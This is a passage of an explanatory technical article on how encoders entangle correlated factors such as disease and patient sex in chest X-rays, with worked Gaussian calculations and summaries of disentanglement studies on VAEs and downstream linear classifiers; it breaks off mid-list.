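# Entangled latent spaces, spurious correlations and causal disentanglement

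## What are encoders, latent spaces, entanglement and spurious correlations?

An encoder is a learned function that turns an observation, such as an image, into a short list of numbers. Many machine learning systems use an encoder to compress the observation and a simpler model to make predictions from the compressed version. An encoder may blend properties of the world that don't causally affect one another, and if two such properties happened to occur together in the training data, the simpler model can rely on the wrong one. Its predictions then fail wherever the two no longer occur together. Causal disentanglement is a proposed remedy that gives each causal factor its own part of the list, so that the simpler model can use only the part it needs.

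### An encoder for chest X-rays

Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs that doctors can see on a chest X-ray. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained neural networks to detect it in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The encoder receives 102,400 brightness values, one for each pixel of a cropped 320 by 320 image, and returns a vector of four numbers, called latents. The latent space is the space of all the vectors the encoder can produce.

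Müller and Berens divide the four latents into two blocks of two. One linear classifier predicts effusion from the first block, and another predicts the patient's sex from the second. A linear classifier multiplies each latent by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Any model that predicts a label from latents is called a downstream classifier, and the block reserved for the label of interest, here effusion, is called the task subspace.

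In this set-up the encoder and the classifiers train together. Often, though, the encoder is trained first and people fit classifiers to its output later, for tasks its makers may not have had in mind. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) treats the two stages separately, with one shared encoder and a separate weight matrix for each task. This separation is useful even when one training run produces both the encoder and the classifiers.

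The training images are an unusual selection. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, an earlier study with the same design, give the exact numbers:

| | No effusion | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,400 | 546 |
| Men | 546 | 10,400 |

Half the images show men and half show effusion. Labeling every man "effusion" and every woman "healthy", without looking at the lungs, would be right 95% of the time. In a group of patients where the correlation between sex and effusion was equally strong but reversed, the same rule would be right 5% of the time.

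### Why two unrelated factors can go together

Effusion, sex, the patient's posture and the make of the scanner are all factors of variation, which are properties of the world that shape the observation and could change independently. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, write the observation as x = g(s), where s = (s₁, s₂, …) lists the factors and g is the whole process that turns them into an image. The encoder maps x to the latents and ideally recovers s.

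The causal graph for the example has nodes for effusion, sex, the image and a common cause of effusion and sex. Effusion and sex each have an arrow to the image, since fluid and anatomy both change the picture. The common cause has an arrow to effusion and another to sex, but no arrow joins those two. Suppose the common cause is where the image came from, either a lung ward that treats mostly men or a screening clinic that serves mostly women. The source then changes the odds of both factors, so they are correlated across the whole collection although neither affects the other. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, assume a graph of this shape and illustrate it with 3D-printed objects. If the printers can make certain shapes only in some colours, shape and colour are correlated, yet changing one would not change the other.

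The way people choose cases can produce the same link without any common cause. Suppose an archive has equal numbers of healthy women, healthy men, women with effusion and men with effusion. If researchers keep every healthy woman and every man with effusion, but only one in nineteen of the rest, they get the table above. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that when inclusion in the data depends on two things, looking only at the included cases creates an association between them. Statisticians call this selection bias, or Berkson's paradox. The link in the X-ray training set arose this way, because the researchers sampled the cases to produce it.

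The arrow from disease to image is also worth checking. Castro and colleagues ask whether digitally editing the image before labelling would have changed the label. It would not change a label that comes from a laboratory test, so in that case the disease causes the image. When annotators label images by looking at them, the arrow runs from image to label. Wang and Jordan (2024) build their theory on that case in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*.

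### When a correlation is spurious

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a factor that neither causes the label nor is an effect of it, so the link need not hold when circumstances change. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) define it in nearly the same way in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, as a statistical but non-causal connection between a feature and the learning task. In Wang and Jordan's example, grass predicts the label "dog" well in many photograph collections but does not cause the label. In the X-ray example, the non-causal factor is patient sex.

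That classification is a claim about the world that the data alone cannot confirm, because a correlation the model should use and one it should ignore can look identical in a table of counts. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) suggests imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the correlation would still hold. Age is correlated with Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and will be in any clinic, so a model should use it. Skin disease may be correlated with race in a data set only because some groups have poorer access to dermatologists, and a model should not rely on that correlation.

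Müller and colleagues acknowledge that disease may correlate with sex for biological reasons as well as through selection. But the 95% in the table comes from the sampling, not from biology, and the whole link between sex and effusion counts as spurious in this example.

### Interventions, and what stays the same

An intervention sets a factor's value from outside instead of observing it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. In the paper's formalism, every variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise. A hard intervention replaces that function with a constant, and a soft intervention changes the function or the noise.

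In the common-cause version of the X-ray example, s₁ is effusion and s₂ is sex. Learning that a patient is a man raises the probability of effusion from 50% to 95%. Setting the patient's sex to male in the model leaves the probability at 50%, because no arrow leads from sex to effusion. Suter and colleagues write this as p(s₁ | do(s₂)) = p(s₁), while p(s₁ | s₂) ≠ p(s₁). The intervention does change the image, because an arrow leads from sex to the image.

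With c for the common cause, the graph splits the joint probability into four pieces:

p(c, s₁, s₂, x) = p(c) · p(s₁ | c) · p(s₂ | c) · p(x | s₁, s₂)

Each piece describes one mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues state a principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one piece leaves the others unchanged. Their example is the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs, but the physics by which altitude determines temperature is nearly the same in both. Likewise, another hospital may have a different p(c) or p(s₁ | c), so the correlation between effusion and sex may be weaker or reversed there, but the last piece, p(x | s₁, s₂), stays the same. This also holds when cases are selected, as long as the selection depends only on effusion and sex, because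 removing most of the healthy men does not change what a healthy man's X-ray looks like.

This is an idealisation, because a new hospital may well have a new scanner, which would change p(x | s₁, s₂) too. Castro and colleagues call that an acquisition shift, and separating effusion from sex does not protect against it.

A correlation shift is the narrower event: a change, between training and use, in how strongly two factors go together, with everything else unchanged. Funke and colleagues want a model trained where the correlation is positive to do about as well where it is zero or negative, and they point out that demographics commonly differ from one hospital to the next. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give the shift a size between 0 and 1. For a non-causal factor s with a finite set of values, and a label y, their formula becomes

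D = ½ · Σₛ √(p(s) · q(s)) · Σᵧ |p(y | s) − q(y | s)|

where p holds in training and q in use. In the X-ray example, with equal numbers of men and women in both settings, a move to patients among whom sex and effusion are unrelated gives D = 0.45, and a full reversal of the table gives D = 0.9. Ye and colleagues set this apart from diversity shift, in which feature values turn up in one setting that never occur in the other, as when a model trained on adults meets children. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models, keeps the same division and attributes the correlations to an unobserved variable that drives both features and labels, which is the common cause of the graph above.

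### Three meanings of "entangled"

In the loosest sense, a representation is entangled when one latent or one block of latents varies with several factors. In Wang and Jordan's example, a single latent encodes both an animal's fur and the background lighting. Some cases of entanglement are much more harmful than others, and small formulas can show the differences. Let e be the amount of fluid and s the patient's sex, coded +1 for men and −1 for women.

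The standard definition compares the learned latents with the true factors. Write f(x) for the true factors, here (e, s), and f̂(x) for the encoder's output. Lachapelle and colleagues call the encoder disentangled if, for every observation x,

f̂(x) = D P f(x)

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the factors, and D is an invertible diagonal matrix, which multiplies each by a constant other than zero. Latents equal to (−3s, 2e) pass. The order and the units are different, but each latent still follows one factor. Statistical independence is no part of this definition, so if fluid and sex correlate in the data, the disentangled latents correlate as well.

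If instead f̂(x) = L f(x) for some other invertible matrix L, the latents are **linearly entangled**. For example, in (e + s, e − s), both latents depend on sex, but no information is lost, since half their sum is e. A linear classifier with the right weights can undo the mixing by itself.

**Nonlinear mixture.** The latents (e · s, s) also contain all the information, since multiplying them gives back e. But more fluid raises the first latent for men and lowers it for women, so no weighted sum of the two can track fluid for both. Suter and colleagues explain that such encodings are hard to rule out when the only training goal is to reconstruct the image from the latents, because the decoder can undo any one-to-one scrambling of the latent space and reconstruct the image equally well. Distorting a single latent without mixing, such as using e³ in place of e, is less serious, and Lachapelle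 and colleagues note that some looser definitions of disentanglement permit it.

**A leaking block.** Müller and Berens's encoder has a block for effusion and a block for sex, and the worry is that the effusion block carries information about sex. This can happen even if no single latent mixes the two. If the effusion block is (e, s), each of its latents is pure, but the block still reveals the patient's sex. Encoding sex in the other block doesn't prevent this, since an encoder with four latents has room to encode sex twice.

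The effusion block unavoidably contains some information about sex, because in the training set, knowing for certain whether a patient has effusion is enough to guess the patient's sex correctly 95% of the time. Leakage is any information about sex beyond that. We can look for it by holding effusion fixed. Among patients with the same amount of fluid, a clean effusion block gives no clue as to who is a man. Conditional mutual information measures how much information two variables share once a third is known, so for a clean block, the conditional mutual information between the block and sex, given effusion, is zero.

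### The encoder and the classifier

Patient sex can enter a prediction through the encoder or through the classifier. Let z(e, s) be the latents for a patient with fluid e and sex s, ignoring all other factors, and let w be the classifier's weights. Comparing a man and a woman with the same amount of fluid, the classifier's total differs by

w · [z(e, +1) − z(e, −1)]

The bracket depends only on the encoder, and w only on the classifier. With disentangled latents (e, s), the bracket is (0, 2), and a classifier with weights (1, ½) still gives the man and the woman outputs that differ by 1. This difference comes from the classifier's weights, since the encoder has already separated e from s. With the linear mixture (e + s, e − s), the bracket is (2, −2). Weights of (½, ½) cancel it and leave only fluid, while weights of (1, 0) give a difference of 2.

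The problem is worse if the classifier receives only the effusion block and the only latent there that responds to fluid is e + ½s. Any nonzero weight on that latent makes the output depend on both fluid and sex, and a weight of zero discards both. Retraining the classifier on better data cannot separate them. Separating them requires a different encoder, or a second latent that the classifier can use to subtract the patient's sex.

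## How does a correlation in the training data get into the encoder?

A latent that mixes fluid with patient sex, such as e + ½s, is often the best solution to the encoder's training problem, with or without labels. When training uses labels and the images are noisy, evidence about sex improves the encoder's estimate of fluid, so combining the two reduces training error. Training without labels usually assumes that the latents are statistically independent, and when the factors are correlated, the encoder can meet that assumption only by mixing them.

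### Training with labels on noisy images

In the X-ray training set, the odds of effusion based on sex alone are 19 to 1 for a man and 1 to 19 for a woman. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence in the image. Suppose a man and a woman have lungs that look the same, and that this appearance is ten times as common with effusion as without. The man's odds become 190 to 1, a probability of 99.5%, and the woman's become 10 to 19, or 34%. The most accurate classifier for such patients would therefore predict effusion for the man but not for the woman. If the appearance were 10,000 times as common with effusion as without, both probabilities would exceed 99.8% and sex would hardly matter.

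Funke and colleagues work out the same effect for two continuous factors, where every quantity has an exact formula. The encoder receives a noisy observation of each factor, x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂. Both factors are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in training is 0.8. The noise terms are independent of each other and of the factors, with variance 0.1. (The paper prints 0.01, but the results in its table follow from 0.1.) The encoder is a 2 × 2 matrix that produces one latent per factor, and a separate readout predicts each factor from its own latent alone. Training minimises only the mean squared error, without the independence penalties that the paper later compares.

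With Cₛ for the covariance matrix of the factors and Cₙ for that of the noise, the best predictor is

ŝ = Cₛ (Cₛ + Cₙ)⁻¹ x

Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between rows, the ingredients are

Cₛ = (1, 0.8; 0.8, 1)

Cₛ + Cₙ = (1.1, 0.8; 0.8, 1.1)

The determinant of the second matrix is 1.1² − 0.8² = 0.57, so its inverse is (1.1, −0.8; −0.8, 1.1) / 0.57. Multiplying the first row of Cₛ by this inverse gives the two weights for s₁:

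weight on x₁ = (1 × 1.1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.57 = 0.46 / 0.57 ≈ 0.81

weight on x₂ = (−1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.1) / 0.57 = 0.08 / 0.57 ≈ 0.14

The best estimate of s₁ is therefore 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂, and the best estimate of s₂ has the same weights swapped. The readout for s₁ receives only the first latent, so the encoder has to add the contribution of x₂. The first latent is then 0.81s₁ + 0.14s₂ plus noise, so the two latents are linearly entangled even though every training example had correct labels for both factors.

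The error of the estimate is 0.19s₁ − 0.14s₂ − 0.81n₁ − 0.14n₂. If the correlation in use is r, the variance of this error is about

0.124 − 0.054r

Since s₁ has variance 1, the share of its variance explained is 1 minus the error. This is 91.9% at the training correlation of 0.8 and 87.6% when the factors are uncorrelated, the two values in the paper's table. The same formula gives 83.3% when the correlation reverses to −0.8. A predictor that used only x₁ would give it a weight of 1/1.1, or 0.91, and explain 90.9% of the variance at any correlation. Using x₂ as well therefore raises the share explained by one percentage point in training, but lowers it by 3.3 points when the correlation disappears and by 7.6 when it reverses.

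The weights come out this way because noise makes up a larger share of the observed difference between the factors than of their observed sum. In training, s₁ + s₂ has a variance of 3.6 and s₁ − s₂ a variance of only 0.4, while the noise adds 0.2 to each. The best predictor therefore keeps 3.6/3.8 = 95% of the observed sum but only 0.4/0.6 = 67% of the observed difference, which pulls the two estimates towards each other. The estimates have a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the factors and 0.73 for the observations. Funke and colleagues also note that the predictions are more correlated than the data.

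### How much the noise matters

If the observations of s₁ and s₂ have different noise variances v₁ and v₂, and the training correlation is ρ, the weight on x₂ in the estimate of s₁ is

ρv₁ / ((1 + v₁)(1 + v₂) − ρ²)

The weight on x₂ is zero when v₁ is zero, however strong the correlation, because a noiseless x₁ already equals s₁ and x₂ has nothing to add. The exception is a perfect correlation with no noise at all, where the formula becomes 0/0 and any split of the weight fits the data equally well. Noise on x₂ reduces its weight. If x₂ were noiseless while v₁ stayed at 0.1, its weight would rise from 0.14 to 0.17. Chest X-rays may be closer to this case, because a patient's sex is probably easier to read from the image than a small effusion.

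The next table applies the same formulas to four noise levels, with equal noise on both observations and a training correlation of 0.8. The last three columns give the variance explained after training, on data with three different correlations.

| Noise variance | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
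| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 59.5% | 36.8% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 13.9% | 4.2% | −5.5% |

A negative value means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. A correlation shift reduces accuracy most in the third row. With less noise, the encoder barely uses the other observation, and with much more noise, there is little accuracy left to lose. Funke and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied correlation strength and noise. The performance of plain supervised training dropped most with strong correlations and intermediate noise.

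They then looked for it in images. In one task the network had to recognise two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, and matching pairs were more common in training. Because the digits are so easy to read, plain supervised training does well when there is little noise, so the researchers masked parts of them. With the masks, accuracy fell when the correlation changed. In another task they selected training images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so that most men smiled and most women didn't. The plain network got 49% of the unsmiling men wrong. The digit task is better evidence that noise is responsible, because the researchers controlled the amount of noise. In CelebA they added none and relied on whatever noise the photographs and labels already contained.

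Label noise doesn't make a model rely systematically on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli analyse linear regression on a core feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature. Ordinary least squares returns the true weights plus an error from the label noise. This error averages out to zero, so on average the regression gives the spurious feature no weight.

A ridge penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights times a constant λ to the training loss, does create that reliance. In the two-variable example, with noiseless observations and plenty of data, λ = 0.1 gives the same weights as the noise did, 0.81 and 0.14, because the penalty also adds 0.1 to the diagonal of the matrix. Bombari and Mondelli show that with limited data the penalty acts as if it were larger than λ. They also prove that the λ with the lowest error on new data from the training distribution lies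 in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still increases with λ. Tuning the penalty on held-out patients from the same hospital would therefore leave the model with some reliance on the spurious feature. Their regression has no encoder, but a penalty on the weights of Funke and colleagues' linear encoder would have the same effect.

### Training without labels

Much of the research on disentanglement tries to do without labels, and its standard tool is the variational autoencoder. The encoder turns each image into a probability distribution over the latents, usually a Gaussian. A second network, the decoder, takes a random draw from that distribution and tries to rebuild the image. Training maximises the average, over all images x, of

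E[log p(x | z)] − D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for the image and p(z) is a fixed distribution called the prior. The first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if they are identical. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the training images, where the likelihood is the probability that the decoder produces those images from latents drawn at random from the prior. The prior nearly always treats the latents as independent.

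Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem using foot length and body height in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If one latent encodes foot length and another encodes height, independent draws from the prior produce short people with very long feet far more often than they occur in the data. The model therefore gives too much probability to images that are rare in the data, which leaves less for the common ones and lowers its likelihood.

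Their Proposition 1 makes this precise. It has three assumptions:

- The prior over the latents is fixed and is a product of separate distributions, p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ).
- The distribution of the true factors, p*(c), is not such a product.
- Some smooth map with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the true factors into the prior.

Under these assumptions, the model's distribution over images can equal the true one if and only if the latents are entangled. "Disentangled" here has the looser meaning that allows distortions such as e³.

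If each latent depended on only one factor, independent latents would imply independent factors, which the second assumption rules out. A disentangled encoder therefore cannot turn the distribution of the factors into the prior, and its likelihood stays below the maximum. A model without this restriction can use the map from the third assumption to match the data exactly, so some entangled model reaches the maximum, though many other entangled models are worse.

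The proposition doesn't strictly apply to real training runs. It assumes a smooth invertible map, which requires continuous factors and as many latents as factors. The study's own models have more latents than factors, and its factors take a limited set of values. The proof also assumes that the decoder has the true image-forming process built in and only has to learn how the latents relate to the factors.

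Two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8 illustrate the result. An encoder can make the latents independent by whitening the factors, which means transforming them into uncorrelated variables of variance 1:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂) / √3.6

z₂ = (s₁ − s₂) / √0.4

The decoder recovers the factors as s₁ = 0.95z₁ + 0.32z₂ and s₂ = 0.95z₁ − 0.32z₂. If z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from the prior, the decoded factors have the right variances and a correlation of 0.8, so the model fits the data perfectly. Each latent depends on both factors. Any rotation of z₁ and z₂ fits just as well. For example, one rotation gives z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = (s₂ − 0.8s₁)/0.6, so the first latent depends only on s₁ and the second depends on both factors. No rotation makes each latent depend on a different single factor, because those latents would be as correlated as the factors, and rotated latents stay uncorrelated.

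The pressure to mix the factors grows with the correlation between them. If the image determines the factors exactly, even the best disentangled model falls short of the maximum average log-likelihood by the mutual information between the factors, which is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) for two Gaussian factors with correlation ρ. This is 0.51 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits) at a correlation of 0.8, but only 0.02 at a correlation of 0.2. When the factors are weakly correlated, other features of the network and its training could easily outweigh the advantage of mixing.

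Noise and the independent prior have opposite effects on the correlation between latents. With noisy observations, the latent for s₁ includes a positive amount of s₂, so the latents become more correlated than the factors. The prior favours latents that are less correlated than the factors, so the encoder has to subtract some of s₂ from s₁, or mix the two in another way that cancels the correlation.

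Adding labels to a model with an independent prior does not necessarily help. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) independently proved a result close to Proposition 1. Their loss is the sum of a term for modelling the images and λ times a term for predicting labelled factors. They show that some entangled encoder has a lower total loss than every disentangled one, unless the disentangled encoder predicts the labels better and λ is above a certain threshold. They write that nobody can estimate this threshold in practice, and that a very large λ makes the image model hard to train. They state the result for factors that cause one another, but their proof assumes only that the factors are dependent, so it also applies to a correlation with a common cause.

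A λ above the threshold can still leave the latents mixed. In the two-Gaussian example with exact labels, a squared-error label loss and λ = 5, the encoder with the lowest total loss has 1.11s₁ − 0.15s₂ as its first latent. A larger λ reduces the mixing but never removes it, because a small amount of mixing improves the fit to the prior more than it worsens the label predictions.

### What autoencoders learned from correlated images

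Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to find out how much this matters in practice. Of these, 2,880 learned without supervision, and the rest tested a possible fix. The unsupervised models cover six variants of the variational autoencoder, each of which changes the training objective to encourage disentanglement: β-VAE, FactorVAE, AnnealedVAE, DIP-VAE-I, DIP-VAE-II and β-TC-VAE. For instance, β-VAE multiplies the divergence from the prior by a constant β, and β-TC-VAE penalises dependence among the latents across the whole data set. Every model has ten latents. The researchers trained each variant with six settings and five random starting points, which makes 180 models per training set.

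The images came from three public collections made for this kind of research: Shapes3D (computer-drawn scenes with one object), dSprites (simple flat shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each training set the researchers correlated one pair of factors, c₁ and c₂, by sampling images with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The study used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and also uncorrelated data. For continuous factors between 0 and 1, the three values correspond to correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

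To measure mixing, they trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict each factor from the latents, using 10,000 examples, and recorded how much each latent contributed. They then linked every factor to every latent, weighted each link by that contribution, and removed all links weaker than some threshold. The entanglement score of two factors is the highest threshold at which shared latents still connect them. Each score in this table is an average over 180 models, and the number in brackets is the median score of the other pairs of factors in the same models.

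| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Shapes3D: object colour, object size | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.07) | not tested | not tested |
| Shapes3D: object colour, viewing angle | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.09) | not tested | not tested |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
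| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The scores rise with the correlation in every row, but the effect is large only on Shapes3D, where it appears in all six variants. At the strongest correlation between size and viewing angle, the variants' average scores range from 0.28 to 0.48. The penalty on dependence in β-TC-VAE did not protect against this, as its average rose from 0.05 with no correlation to 0.41 with the strongest.

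The results for the robot arm are much less convincing. Träuble and colleagues also computed the scores from the mutual information between latents and factors. Computed this way, the score for the dSprites pair rises from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 with the strongest correlation, but the score for the robot arm pair rises only from 0.49 to 0.54. The models were therefore already mixing the arm's two movements when these were uncorrelated in the training data.

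Träuble and colleagues conclude that the methods still separate weakly correlated factors but fail on strongly correlated ones. The Shapes3D results are the strongest evidence for this, and they agree with the likelihood calculation, in which a weak correlation barely lowers a disentangled model's likelihood.

Among the 180 models trained on Shapes3D with the strongest correlation between object size and viewing angle, the one with the best DCI score, a standard measure of disentanglement, still mixes these two factors. It separates the uncorrelated factors well, but two of its ten latents each encode both size and angle. Changing one of these latents and decoding the result moved size and angle together along the line where most of the training data lie. Changing the other moved them at right angles to that line. The two latents are the sum and the difference from the whitening example.

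Independence alone would have allowed any rotation of the two latents. Träuble and colleagues cite a theoretical result that variational autoencoders tend to learn latents whose effects are locally perpendicular, and this probably explains why the model learns this pair. In the Gaussian example, z₁ and z₂ have perpendicular effects on the two factors, (0.95, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.32), whereas the effects in the alternative with z₁ = s₁ are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), which are not perpendicular.

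The same model correctly reconstructed images whose combinations of size and viewing angle had practically zero probability in the training data. On a plot of the two blended latents, the training images form a slanted grid, with lines of equal size crossing lines of equal angle, and the new images fall where the grid would continue. So this model mixed size and angle almost linearly and lost little information, which is why a linear correction based on a few labels can often undo the mixing. The detailed evidence comes from this model and four others, all chosen for their high DCI scores, so it doesn't show that entangled encoders are typically this orderly.

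This kind of mixing is easy to miss. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation in the training data grew, even on uncorrelated test images. But a measure of unfairness increased with the correlation. It treats one of the two correlated factors as a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, and measures how much predictions of the other factor depend on it.

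### Later tests

These small models from 2021 were trained on simple images with one correlated pair of factors at a time, and Träuble and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to high-resolution images. In a larger study, *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models on the same three collections, with up to 14 patterns of correlation. They correlated up to three pairs of factors at once, and in some training sets they correlated one factor with all the others. The table shows the median DCI disentanglement score (100 is perfect) of their β-VAE models on uncorrelated test images.

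| | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| dSprites | 32.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | not possible | 11.4 |
| MPI3D | 25.6 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |

A single correlated pair of factors does not change the Shapes3D score, perhaps because the score averages over all factors and hides the effect of one pair. Three pairs lower it by almost half. On dSprites, one pair lowers the score by more than two thirds. Roth and colleagues also found that increasing β, which pushes the latents harder towards independence, made disentanglement worse on correlated data, which is fairly direct evidence that the independent prior causes the problem. The study confirms the earlier one with more models and harder correlations, but it uses the same image collections and the same family of networks, so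 it provides little evidence about larger encoders.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) suggests that correlated data doesn't have to cause mixing if the training objective has no independence term. Its method trains a model so that latents from different images can be recombined into valid new images. On Shapes3D, the model's DCI score was 0.84 without correlation, and 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80 with one, two and three correlated pairs. Each score comes from only three training runs, and the method also differs from β-VAE in other ways, so the missing independence term may not be what explains the result.

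*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a model can recover dependent factors without labels. Its model allows the latents to be dependent, so Proposition 1 of Träuble and colleagues doesn't apply. The main conditions are that different factors change the observation in perpendicular directions at every point, and that every combination of factor values can occur. The X-ray data would meet the condition on combinations, since the training set includes some women with effusion and some men without it. The condition on directions is more doubtful, because fluid and anatomy would have to change the brightness of the pixels in perpendicular directions in every patient, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

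## Why does the downstream classifier use the non-causal factor?

Linear mixing of the latents often makes no difference to how much a classifier relies on patient sex. A linear classifier that receives every latent can undo the mixing and make the same predictions as it would with disentangled latents. Its reliance on sex then comes from the training data and the training method.

### A linear classifier can undo linear mixing

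Lachapelle and colleagues prove this for maximum-likelihood training, which picks the weights that make the training labels most probable. Ordinary least squares and plain logistic regression both work this way. Suppose the latents are linearly entangled, so f̂(x) = L f(x) for an invertible matrix L. With the weights written as a row vector w, the classifier's total is

w f̂(x) = (wL) f(x)

Weights w on the mixed latents therefore have the same effect as weights wL on the true factors. Since L is invertible, every set of weights on the true factors has a counterpart on the mixed latents, and training chooses from the same predictions in both cases. If w* is the best choice for the true factors, the best choice for the mixed latents is w*L⁻¹, and

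w*L⁻¹ f̂(x) = w*L⁻¹L f(x) = w* f(x)

For example, suppose training on the separate latents (e, s) gives weights (1, ½), so the total is e + ½s, where ½s is the contribution from sex. Training on the mixed latents (e + s, e − s) would give weights (¾, ¼), which produce the same total. The two classifiers agree on every image, including images from a hospital where the correlation is reversed, so a correlation shift harms both equally.

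Lachapelle and colleagues cite a proof that many common methods, including image classifiers, contrastive learning and autoregressive language models, determine their latents only up to an invertible linear map, so the latents may be linearly mixed. But the result on downstream classifiers holds only if the mixing is exactly linear, the classifier receives all the latents, training does not penalise the weights, and there is a single best set of weights.

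### When mixing does matter

The clearest exception is a classifier that receives only some of the latents. Let f₁ and f₂ be Gaussian factors with mean 0, variance 1 and a training correlation of ρ = 0.8, and let the label be f₁ itself. The encoder produces

z₁ = (f₁ + f₂) / √2

z₂ = (f₁ − f₂) / √2

A regression on both latents recovers f₁ exactly, as (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and a correlation shift does it no harm. Now suppose that z₁ is in the task subspace and z₂ is not. The best weight on z₁ alone is its covariance with the label divided by its variance:

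[(1 + ρ) / √2] / (1 + ρ) = 1/√2

The prediction is then (f₁ + f₂)/2, and its error is (f₁ − f₂)/2. If the factors have correlation r at test time, the error has variance (1 − r)/2, so the prediction explains (1 + r)/2 of the label's variance. This is 90% at the training correlation of 0.8, 50% when the factors are uncorrelated and 10% when the correlation reverses to −0.8. The training correlation ρ cancels out of the weight, so training the regression on balanced data would give the same predictions.

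A second exception is a penalty that favours sparse (mostly zero) weights, which helps when a task depends on only a few of many factors. With unlimited data, the best weights on the mixed latents are w*L⁻¹. If the encoder only reorders and rescales the factors, these weights have as many nonzero entries as w*, but other mixing usually adds more. Predicting fluid takes one nonzero weight on (e, s) and two on (e + s, e − s). A classifier limited to one nonzero weight would have to use e + s or e − s, both of which contain sex.

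Lachapelle and colleagues simulated the effect with 100 correlated Gaussian factors, five of which determined the label. They mixed the factors with a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the latent space without stretching it. They compared lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many to zero, with ridge regression, which penalises their squares. With 25 training examples, lasso on the true factors explained more than half the variance in new data, while lasso on the mixed latents and both ridge regressions explained almost none. Lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the true factors but needed 150 on the mixed latents. This advantage shrank when 80 of the 100 factors determined the label. The new data had the same correlations as the training data, so the simulation measures how many examples a classifier needs, not how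 well it performs when the correlations change.

Ridge regression performed equally well on both sets of latents because rotating the latents doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. Mixing that stretches the latent space does change the ridge predictions, and can improve them. With the two factors above, f₁ as the label, and a ridge penalty of 0.1, the prediction from the disentangled latents (f₁, f₂) is 0.81f₁ + 0.14f₂, as in the earlier ridge example, which relies partly on the wrong factor. The whitened latents (f₁ + f₂)/√3.6 and (f₁ − f₂)/√0.4 are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the penalty shrinks both weights by the same proportion. The prediction is then 0.91f₁, with no contribution from f₂, so here the entangled encoder protects against the shift, unlike the disentangled one.

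A shortage of training examples does not by itself favour disentangled latents, since the invariance holds for any number of examples that leaves a single best set of weights. It does make an unnecessary factor expensive. When fluid and sex are strongly correlated, a small sample contains little information about which of them deserves the weight. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) derives the cost for linear regression. With n examples, label noise of variance σ² and one latent of variance 1 per factor, the expected extra error in use is

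- σ²/n for a regression on the right latent alone
- 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)) for a regression on both latents, if the factors are uncorrelated in use

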